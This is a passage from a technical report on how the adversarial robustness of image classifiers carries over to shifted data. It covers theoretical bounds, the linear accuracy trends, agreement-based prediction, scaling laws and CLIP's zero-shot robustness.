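- λ is the lowest combined error, without an attack, that any single classifier of the same family could reach on the two domains. It is large if no classifier suits both.
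- K covers the risk of being misled by a finite sample. It grows with the family's capacity to fit random labels and shrinks as the number of images rises.
- L is the fastest rate at which the model's scores can change within the attacker's reach of an OOD image.

The attack affects D and the last term. Without an attacker, ε is zero, the last term vanishes and D becomes an ordinary measure of the distance between domains. Adding an attacker can only increase D or leave it the same, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The limit on robust error is therefore never lower than the corresponding limit on clean error. Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to reduce L, which may partly explain why some robustness remains after a shift.

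This doesn't explain the falling survival share. D compares attacked OOD images with unattacked ID images, so for a vulnerable model it is above zero even if the two domains are identical. D therefore combines the model's existing vulnerability with whatever the shift adds.

Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, prove a bound that starts from the error under attack on ID data, which is closer to what the robust line uses. The bound also includes the discrepancy between attacked ID and attacked OOD images, and a measure of how flexibly pairs of classifiers can disagree. For linear models, they show that this flexibility is always greater under attack, and conclude that robustness is intrinsically harder to transfer than clean accuracy. This makes the guarantee weaker, but it doesn't show that the actual loss is larger. They also find that a low ID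 error under attack implies a low OOD error without an attack, up to a remainder that depends on the attack budget. Adversarial training may therefore protect clean accuracy on new images better than it protects robust accuracy.

*DART* (2024) gives a bound with a similar structure, but measures both the distance between domains and the lowest joint error on a worst-case version of the target domain. That joint error may be larger than it would be without an attack, and computing it requires labels for the target images.

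Like the standard bounds for clean accuracy, none of these bounds implies a line. Suppose the extra terms in Deng and colleagues' bound add up to 40 points for some family of networks. A network with 50% ID robust accuracy is then guaranteed at least 10% on shifted images, and one with 60% is guaranteed at least 20%. The first could score 45% and the second 25%, so the bound doesn't determine which is better on shifted images. Its guaranteed minimum also rises by a full point for each point of ID robust accuracy, which is steeper than any of the fitted lines for natural shifts or corruptions. The bound in *TAROT* is even further from a line, because it doesn't include ID robust accuracy, and both D and L vary between models.

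Models lie on a line only if the shift affects them in a regular way. The Gaussian model assumes this regularity by applying the same α and γ to every classifier, whereas the bounds must hold even for the classifier that the shift hurts most.

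## How far can the line be used for prediction?

The line for robust accuracy works best for comparing models similar to those Li and colleagues tested. Prediction is harder when nobody has labelled the shifted images, and hardest for future models far more robust than any they tested.

### Choosing between existing models

To use the line, a tester attacks a new model on familiar images only and reads its OOD robust accuracy off the line. This saves 79 of the 80 rounds of attack in the image-shift test. How far off the answer is likely to be follows from the earlier formula for R². With slope a and variance v in ID robust accuracy, the typical miss is

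a√v · √((1 − R²)/R²)

Suppose that ID robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and the slope is 0.7. The typical miss is then 0.7 points at an R² of 0.99 and 2.3 points at 0.90. Either is good enough for a rough forecast, but ranking two models is more demanding because both can miss. If the misses are independent and follow a normal distribution, the model that leads on familiar images also leads on shifted ones with these probabilities:

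| Lead in ID robust accuracy | R² = 0.99 | R² = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 76% | 58% |
| 2 points | 92% | 66% |
| 5 points | over 99% | 86% |
| 10 points | over 99% | 98% |

The first column suits the average over all shifts on CIFAR-10, and the second is closer to many single shifts.

In 168 of the 190 possible pairs (88%) of the 20 models in Li and colleagues' ImageNet table, the model with higher ID robust accuracy also has higher OOD robust accuracy. The top three models are in the same order on both. But some of the errors are large. One vision transformer with 48.3% ID robust accuracy has 20.4% OOD, which is higher than the OOD robust accuracy of four models with 51.7% to 52.7% ID. Another transformer has almost the same ID robust accuracy, 47.9%, but only 15.8% OOD.

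The HAT network that collapses under noise shows how an outlier can mislead a tester who chooses between networks by ID robust accuracy alone. On familiar images, its robust accuracy is about one point higher than that of a network of the same size trained with AWP, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. On shifted images, the AWP network does better, averaging 38.2% to the HAT network's 35.1%, and its lead is far larger on noisy images. In Li and colleagues' overall OOD ranking, which also counts unfamiliar attacks, the HAT network falls from 22nd place to 57th.

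A high R² for the whole collection gives no warning of such cases. It can even come mostly from a few very bad models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ways of predicting clean accuracy on shifted data, and in one test a few models with accuracies below 40% produced an R² of 0.912 between predicted scores and true accuracies. The rank correlation was only 0.475. (Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the 20 ImageNet models above, it is 0.90.)

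The sensible procedure is to shortlist a few models by ID robust accuracy, then attack them on images like those expected in practice.

### Predicting without labels

Somebody has to label the shifted images before anyone can fit the line. This is often the expensive part, since a hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of scans and no diagnoses attached to them. For clean accuracy, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this that uses how often models agree with each other. The simplest version has four steps:

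1. Run a collection of networks on ID images and on unlabelled OOD images.
2. For each pair of networks, record the share of images to which both give the same label, separately for the ID and OOD images.
3. Convert these shares to probits and fit a straight line to OOD agreement against ID agreement. This gives a slope a and an offset b.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use the same a and b for accuracy: Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

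Only the ID accuracies in the last step require labels, and those labels already exist.

The last step relies on an empirical finding. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, with nearly the same slope and offset. This is not guaranteed, because two networks can agree by making the same mistake. It also seems to depend on the kind of model. For CIFAR-10 images in fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines have different slopes and offsets.

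A second version also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on the OOD images. For networks 1 and 2, it assumes that

mean OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + a · (mean ID accuracy − ID agreement)

where every quantity is a probit and each mean is over the two networks. Each pair gives one such equation, and least squares then finds the OOD accuracies that best fit all of them. This requires at least three networks. The last column of the table gives this version's average error.

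| OOD data | Accuracy line: slope, offset | Agreement line: slope, offset | R², agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
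| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

On iWildCam and Camelyon17, the R² for agreement is low, so the tester can tell that the predictions are unreliable. Baek and colleagues regard this as the method's main advantage over other methods, which also do badly on these datasets but give no sign of it.

CIFAR-10.2 is more troubling because agreement follows a line almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), but that line differs from the accuracy line. For a network with 93% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 80.1%. This four-point gap can't be detected from the R² of the agreement line.

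### Agreement under attack

Li and colleagues tested whether agreement also follows a line under attack by measuring how often pairs of their CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models agreed on adversarial examples. The R² between ID and OOD agreement was 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. They conclude that Baek and colleagues' method can predict OOD robust accuracy too.

This is promising, but it covers only the third of the four steps. Li and colleagues do not report prediction error, and the CIFAR-10.2 result shows that predictions can be off by several points even when the agreement line is nearly perfect. Both datasets have labels, so it would be simple to predict each model's OOD robust accuracy from agreement and compare it with the measured value.

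Under impulse noise, the linear fit for robust accuracy has an R² of only 0.81 for these models, well below the 0.95 for agreement. A tester who saw only the agreement line would probably expect more reliable predictions than the robust accuracies justify, although the two fits may not cover exactly the same models.

An attack normally tries to lower the score of the correct label, which is unknown for unlabelled images. The tester could instead attack the label that the model gives to the unattacked image. For images the model gets right, this is the same attack. The other images count as failures anyway in robust accuracy, but the labels that models give them under attack still affect agreement and could shift the line.

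### How widely agreement works for clean accuracy

Later studies have tested agreement on many more models and datasets, but none with an attacker. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines models lightly fine-tuned from one large pretrained network. These models tend to make the same mistakes on shifted images, so they agree too often and the agreement line is too close to the diagonal.

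The remedy was to start each model's final layer from different random values, which gave an average error on CIFAR-10-C of 14.6% of the true accuracy. Shuffling the training data instead gave an error of 37.0%, and training each model on a different random tenth of the data gave 35.9%. Leaving out the corruptions on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less reduced the error to 5.4%, so a low R² is a useful warning. The method was unreliable for pretrained models that had no extra training.

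Robust models could have a similar problem if they share too much of their training. Many of the models in Li and colleagues' collection differ only in a setting such as the batch size. However, they were trained from scratch, which usually makes networks' mistakes less alike than light fine-tuning does.

Yu and colleagues compared ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 models. Agreement had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on 20 of the datasets, more than any other method. The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.850 on CIFAR-10.1, but only 0.197 on ImageNet-A, where the line for robust accuracy is also weak. On Camelyon17 it was −0.637, so choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to select a bad one.

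Most of the ten methods did well on artificial corruptions and much worse on natural shifts. Success with impulse noise is therefore weak evidence that agreement would predict robust accuracy on restyled pictures or images from another hospital.

### A model with perfect ID robustness

Li and colleagues also use the line to ask what would happen if a future model withstood every attack on familiar images. They extend the line to an ID robust accuracy of 100%:

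predicted limit = slope × 100 + intercept

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, averaging the lines for natural shifts and corruptions gives a limit of 0.715 × 100 − 5.23, or about 66%. The table compares the limits with the most robust model in each of the paper's leaderboards.

| Models | Best ID robust accuracy | The same model's OOD robust accuracy | Predicted OOD limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 70.7% | 44.4% | 66% |
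| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 85.0% | 60.8% | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.8% | 23.6% | 43% |

For individual shifts, the limits run from almost 0% to 100%, where Li and colleagues cap any line that would go higher. Fog on ImageNet is one of the worst cases, with a slope of only 0.12, which they round to 0.1. Even if the best ImageNet model improved from 59.8% to 100% on familiar images, its robust accuracy in fog would rise by only 4.8 points, to roughly 8%.

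Li and colleagues conclude that, if the linear trend continues, improving ID robustness with existing methods is unlikely to make models robust on shifted images.

If the trend continues, the estimates are quite precise. Suppose the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ collection is equivalent to only 38 independent models, with an average ID robust accuracy of 45%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a typical error of 0.7 points around the line. The estimate at 100% ID robust accuracy then has a 95% margin of error of only about ±1.3 points. But this calculation assumes the trend stays linear, and no model in the collection has an ID robust accuracy near 100%.

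### The limit depends on the scale

Li and colleagues use ordinary percentages instead of the probit scale. This makes little difference among existing models, but it determines the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at 100% ID accuracy. On the probit scale, 100% is at infinity, so any line with a positive slope predicts 100% OOD accuracy when ID accuracy reaches 100%, whatever the data.

The size of the effect is easy to see with two CIFAR-10 models, the PreActResNet-18 (43.3% ID, 25.3% OOD) and the WideResNet-70-16 (70.7% ID, 44.4% OOD). A straight line through both points on each scale gives

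ordinary scale: OOD = 0.697 × ID − 4.88

probit scale: Φ⁻¹(OOD) = 0.735 × Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.541

The predictions below are this report's own illustration, not published estimates.

| ID robust accuracy | OOD prediction, ordinary scale | OOD prediction, probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 80% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| 90% | 57.9% | 65.6% |
| 95% | 61.3% | 74.8% |
| 99% | 64.1% | 87.9% |
| 100% | 64.8% | 100% |

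Between the two models, the predictions differ by less than one point, and individual models often miss the line by at least that much. At 90% ID robustness the predictions differ by almost 8 points, and at 99% by almost 24. The comparison at 90% may matter most in practice, because ID robustness may level off around there.

Work on clean accuracy offers some reasons to prefer the probit scale. In Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty and classifier skill, the line is exactly straight on the probit scale if difficulty is normally distributed and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a closer fit on the probit scale for CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.996 compared with 0.981 on the ordinary scale.

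Neither argument carries over easily to robust accuracy. In Recht and colleagues' model, a classifier with enough skill can label any image correctly, whatever its difficulty. Under attack, some shifted images may be impossible for any classifier to label reliably. Fog, for example, may remove so much contrast that a permitted perturbation can change what the picture shows. If that were true of 20% of the images, robust accuracy could not exceed 80%, and both scales would be wrong.

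A good fit doesn't show which scale is right either. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared scores on an established reading test with scores on four new sets of questions. On one set, R² was 0.99 on both scales. Across the four sets, the slopes ranged from 0.92 to 1.36 on the ordinary scale but from 0.83 to 0.95 on the probit scale, so the choice of scale can even determine whether the slope is above or below 1.

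Mania and Sra, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), suggest that the good probit fit for ImageNet models might be a coincidence. They found that two connected straight segments on the ordinary scale also fit well. A trend can also be curved on both scales, as *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports for datasets with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature, such as the background, tends to occur with a particular class. Without such correlations, the probit scale did straighten the trend.

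### Which data would decide

The most useful evidence would come from CIFAR-10 models with around 90% ID robust accuracy against the usual ℓ∞ attack. At that accuracy, the gap between the two predictions is much larger than the usual distance between a model and the line. Until such models exist, researchers could attack current ones with a smaller perturbation budget, which would raise both ID and OOD robust accuracy. The resulting line would be different, but it would show on which scale the relationship stays straight at high accuracies. Researchers should also fit each shift separately, because the average of several straight probit lines is generally curved.

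The published CIFAR-10 ℓ2 results already allow a small test, since those models have higher robust accuracies. This check is also the report's own. Of the 19 models in Li and colleagues' ℓ2 table, 16 have ID robust accuracies between 66.1% and 80.6%. Lines fitted to those 16 on each scale give these predictions for the other three:

| ID robust accuracy | Predicted OOD, ordinary scale | Predicted OOD, probit scale | Measured OOD |
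|---|---|---|---|
| 82.4% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| 83.7% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 59.4% |
| 85.0% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 60.8% |

Predictions on the ordinary scale are off by 0.3 points on average, against 1.2. This mildly supports Li and colleagues' choice, but two of the three models come from the same research project, and the test extends the line by less than five points. Extending the line from the best ℓ∞ model to 100% would go 29 points beyond the data on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet.

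### Why the limits are not bounds

Even on the right scale, the fitted line is not an upper bound, because it runs through the middle of the models and so some lie above it.

One of the predicted limits has already proved too low. Li and colleagues made the same calculation for unfamiliar attacks on familiar images, and predicted a limit of 35% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models. The most robust model in their ℓ2 table scores 36.7% on those attacks, with an ID robust accuracy of only 85.0%. This is probably because the limit comes from a single line fitted to two groups of models with separate trends. No model in the tables exceeds a limit for dataset shift, where the fits are much closer.

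Li and colleagues present the limits as estimates for existing training methods and their variants, and they are reasonable for that purpose. A new method might follow a different line, as networks pretrained on ImageNet did for clean accuracy on iWildCam. The 43% estimate for ImageNet therefore applies if researchers keep raising ID robustness in the same ways as before and the trend stays straight on the ordinary scale.

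## Do larger models and more training data change the line?

A model can gain robust accuracy on shifted images by moving along the line or by rising above it. Between any two models,

change in OOD robust accuracy = slope × change in ID robust accuracy + change in adversarial effective robustness

When natural shifts and corruptions are weighted equally, the slope is about 0.715 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 0.49 for the ImageNet models. A technique changes the line only through the last term. Li and colleagues measured both terms in small groups of published models that differ mainly in size, training data or architecture.

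### Model size

The table compares the smallest and largest network in each of three families. The ConvNeXts are modern convolutional networks with a few extra convolution layers at the input, called a "convolutional stem".

| Family | Parameters (millions) | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Adversarial effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 36 → 415 | 60.9% → 64.8% | 38.5% → 41.4% | +0.35 → +0.42 |
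| ResNet, ImageNet | 26 → 60 | 32.0% → 43.6% | 9.2% → 14.1% | −0.53 → −1.26 |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem, ImageNet | 50 → 198 | 52.7% → 57.8% | 19.4% → 23.1% | −0.42 → +0.80 |

An elevenfold increase in size moves the WideResNets along the line. OOD robust accuracy rises by 2.9 points, and the line predicts a rise of 2.8. The difference, 0.07 points before rounding, is well within chance, since the small size of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 alone gives each network's OOD average a sampling error of about 0.2 points.

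Scaling up moves the two ImageNet families in opposite directions relative to the line. The ResNets gain 4.9 points on shifted images, less than the 5.6 the line predicts, while the ConvNeXts gain 3.7, more than the predicted 2.5. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up improves adversarial effective robustness under dataset shift, but they base this on an average over three families. That average rises only from −0.20 to −0.01, and the ConvNeXts are the one family with a substantial rise.

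Some of the disagreement may come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that bends. The largest ResNet and the smallest ConvNeXt, which are in the middle of the range, are further below the line than the smallest ResNet and the largest ConvNeXt, or nearly so. A line drawn through those two outer models on the probit scale dips below the straight line between them when plotted on the ordinary scale. The largest ResNet is 1.3 points below the straight line but only 0.5 points below the probit line. For the smallest ConvNeXt, the shortfall shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 points. Both size effects therefore look considerably smaller on the probit scale.

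Model size has a more consistent effect under unfamiliar attacks, where adversarial effective robustness falls in all three families, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The larger models still withstand these attacks slightly better than the smaller ones, but they fall below the line because their robustness to the familiar attack improves much more.

### Extra training images

Li and colleagues also compare three versions of a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with different supplementary images.

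| Extra images | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Adversarial effective robustness | OOD clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 35.9% | +0.30 | 67.0% |
| Synthetic | 66.2% | 42.8% | +0.74 | 70.7% |
| Real | 66.0% | 42.6% | +0.71 | 73.2% |

Extra images help a great deal. The synthetic ones add 6.9 points of OOD robust accuracy, but 6.4 of those points are what the line predicts from the higher ID robust accuracy. Real images do no better than synthetic ones under attack, though they help more when there is no attacker. (The network with synthetic images comes from a later paper than the other two, so its training may differ in other details.)

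The small rise above the line doesn't continue as the synthetic data improve. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained with images from a better generator, has 4.5 points more ID robust accuracy than the synthetic version in the table but is 0.9 points below the line. Their smaller WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million such images, is about 0.6 points below it. One plausible reason is that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 produces more of what CIFAR-10 already contains, which should help most on the CIFAR-10 test set.

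### Architecture

Architecture makes a larger difference. The four ImageNet networks below come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. ViT-B compares every patch with every other, while Swin-B compares patches only within small windows and merges them in stages.

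| Network | Parameters (millions) | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Adversarial effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 87 | 45.9% | 18.0% | +1.51 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 56.0% | 21.7% | +0.33 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 56.3% | 21.5% | −0.07 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6% | 14.1% | −1.26 |

ViT-B has the highest adversarial effective robustness, but Swin-B has higher robust accuracy on shifted images because it leads by 10.4 points on in-distribution (ID) images. At a slope of 0.49, that lead predicts an advantage of about 5.0 points on shifted images. ViT-B exceeds its predicted accuracy by 1.6 points more than Swin-B does, which reduces Swin-B's advantage to 3.4 points. On ImageNet, one point of adversarial effective robustness offsets about two points of ID robust accuracy, so ViT-B would overtake Swin-B on shifted images if it came within about three points of it on ID images.

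The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10. With random cropping, the simplest data augmentation, a ViT-B is 0.5 points above the line and a WideResNet-34-10 is 0.6 points below it. The WideResNet still has higher OOD robust accuracy, at 31.6% compared with 28.9% for the ViT-B.

Being a transformer is not enough to put a model above the line. XCiT-L12, another transformer in Li and colleagues' ImageNet table, is about 1.6 points below it. A different ViT-B, from a project that also trained ConvNeXts, is about 2.7 points above it. That project's version with a convolutional stem has 6.6 points more ID robust accuracy but only 1.3 points more OOD, so it is 0.9 points above the line. If the stem is responsible, it improves robustness mainly on in-distribution images.

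### What robustness costs on unattacked images

Liu and colleagues trained their networks for ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. They tested the models under attack and, separately, on shifted images without an attack. They concluded that resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the images inherently trade off within any one architecture. The table gives clean accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

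| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% → 66.1% | 84.3% → 78.1% | 75.8% → 73.4% |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 17.9% → 9.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 13.2% → 12.7% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.1% → 2.6% | 41.3% → 14.1% | 11.4% → 8.9% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 35.4% → 40.3% | 53.5% → 59.4% | 32.8% → 50.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.4% → 13.2% | 23.9% → 25.2% | 10.9% → 22.2% |
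| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 23.0% → 21.8% | 40.1% → 45.1% | 23.7% → 35.7% |

The trade-off depends heavily on the shift. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 27 points on hard photographs but raises it on all three sets that change image style. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on fine texture. This fits the pattern, since a sketch keeps an object's shape but loses its texture.

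Adversarial training improves ViT-B's average over the shifted sets, which makes it an apparent exception to the trade-off. But an ordinary ViT-B does poorly when trained only on ImageNet. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection of 14 million images, the ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one on every set in the table. That comparison mixes the effects of adversarial training and more data, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off is for this architecture.

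A trade-off within each architecture also leaves room for progress between architectures. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L matches an ordinary ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and beats it on the other five sets, besides resisting attacks. (Its lead on ImageNet-A is partly built in, because that set leaves out photographs that a ResNet-50 could classify.)

### How far can scale raise ID robustness?

If increasing model size and training data mostly moves models along the line, the benefit on shifted images depends on how far along the line models can get. Two groups have fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. These formulas predict a network's performance from the resources used to train it.

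Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets, varying network size, training length, loss and the number of attack steps. Among the best networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01 (R² = 0.76). On that curve, a hundred times more compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 63%.

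This is probably too pessimistic. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, and they note that robustness grows faster with compute when a network has extra data. Their best network reached 60.1%. When they followed a published recipe that had given 63.6%, they got only 59.9%, despite checking their code and settings carefully, so some of the shortfall may come from undocumented details.

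Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data and included its quality in the formula. They measured quality by FID, which is zero for a perfect match with real CIFAR-10 images. From 238 training runs they derived several versions of the law. One of them, slightly rearranged, is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

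where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that only better images can lower. A separate fit converts loss to robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% × loss

Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including repeats. With an FID of 1.65, their best generator's value, the three terms are

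0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

which converts to 73.6%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The match is slightly flattering, because the law predicts accuracy against a PGD attack that usually gives figures about a point higher, and the training data also included some real images.

The floor makes up four fifths of the loss, so an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images of the same quality would reach only about 84%. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%, the plateau Bartoldson and colleagues report. Another version of their law has a floor of 0.52, which would put the limit nearer 87%. Both figures come from extrapolating the formula well beyond any network or generator they tested.

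The computation required becomes impractical long before robust accuracy reaches its limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited real data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their record-setting network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

Using the same compute better has brought more practical gains. The law implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

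The formula describes WideResNets, and other designs may follow a different one. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that a large transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Size alone contributed little, since ViT-L/2 beat the smaller ViT-B/2 by 0.9 points at equal training length. Training ViT-L/2 five times longer added another 2.8 points.

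Synthetic data mattered much more. Under a PGD attack, ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic. This may explain why earlier transformers did badly on small datasets.

### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A limit below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to label correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

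The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some had become too confusing to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had, for example, given a horse the features of a dog. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true label, even on familiar images.

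Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.5% on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly label every image the network got right.

That is close to the scaling law's 90% plateau, but the agreement is weak evidence for either number. The people were all members of the research team, and they averaged only about 64% on the attacked images and 89% on the originals. So they would have mislabelled roughly 300 of these images even without an attack, which accounts for about three of the nearly ten percentage points they lose.

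Human accuracy also depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a future, more robust network might produce more invalid images, which would lower average human accuracy below 90%.

### What the line predicts for the current leaders

A copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2 April 2026 ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack designed for MeanSparse, slightly below that of the original network. The leaderboard doesn't include Wu and colleagues' result of 74.97%.

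In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported robust accuracy of just over 60% on ImageNet for a Swin transformer. In 2025, Wu and colleagues noted that transformers led RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard.

For the 73.71% network, the published line predicts

0.715 × 73.71 − 5.23 ≈ 47%

The network's OOD robust accuracy of 48% is a prediction. The true figure could well be nearer 46% or 47%, because the network closely follows the training recipe of Wang and colleagues' WideResNet, which fell slightly short of its own prediction. That WideResNet scored 44.4% on shifted images, and this network's three-point lead on familiar images should add about two points to that.

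If ID robust accuracy levels off at 90%, the same line gives about 59% on shifted images, below the 66% that Li and colleagues calculated for a perfectly robust model. Better synthetic images and more compute could bring CIFAR-10 models closer to 59%. For models to exceed 59%, either a technique would have to raise adversarial effective robustness by far more than the point or two that separates the architectures tested so far, or the relationship would have to bend upwards at high accuracies, as the probit scale implies.

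## Does web-scale pretraining combine both kinds of robustness?

Almost all the models so far were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, sometimes with extra images of the same sort. These training sets contain few sketches or cartoons, so adversarial training on them does little to prepare a network for attacks on such images. A billion web images include plenty of sketches and cartoons, so a network adversarially trained on them might resist attacks on pictures that are unfamiliar to an ImageNet model.

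Most work on this idea starts from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn a picture and a text into lists of numbers of the same length. Training pushes the lists for an image and its own caption to point in similar directions, and those for mismatched pairs to point in different ones. To classify an image x, the user writes a prompt t for every class, such as "A photo of a truck", and picks the class with the largest

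cos(φ(x), ψ(t))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. An attacker perturbs x until a wrong prompt matches it better than the right one.

### What is unfamiliar to a web-trained model?

ImageNet-R is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but whether it is OOD for CLIP is doubtful, since CLIP's training images probably include many paintings, tattoos and toys. ImageNet isn't CLIP's training distribution either. Researchers usually still treat ImageNet as the reference set and compare its variants with it, but a high score on a variant may mean only that CLIP's training data included similar images.

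*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet networks of the same design. The table shows accuracy for one pair. The first three attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Test | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.6% | 49.4% |
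| ImageNet-R | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| One-step attack computed on a different network | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| Attack that only queries the model's outputs | 75.5% | 42.8% |
| Multi-step gradient attack on the model itself | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong class name written on the image | 80.1% | 45.6% |

CLIP does very well on ImageNet-R, and all the CLIP models had positive effective robustness on natural shifts. On synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP models averaged 11.8 points lower than the standard networks. Part of that deficit comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on ImageNet. For example, the attack computed on a different network lowers both models' accuracy by only four or five points. The query attack does hurt CLIP more, lowering its accuracy by 24 points and the standard network's by 9. Neither model has any useful resistance to the multi-step gradient attack, so ordinary web-scale training doesn't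 provide adversarial robustness.

CLIP learns from captioned images, and text in an image often matches its caption. An attacker can therefore change CLIP's prediction by writing a class name on an image, such as "boathouse" on a photograph of an eagle.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also suspected that CLIP had trained on some of the natural test images, or on close copies. They removed test images that resembled images in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's unreleased training set. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose artificial textures are unlikely to appear on the web. They concluded that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. How much it explains is uncertain, since they could check only a fraction of the training data. Removing the similar images may also leave a harder test set, even if CLIP never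 trained on any of them.

### Fine-tuning a finished CLIP model

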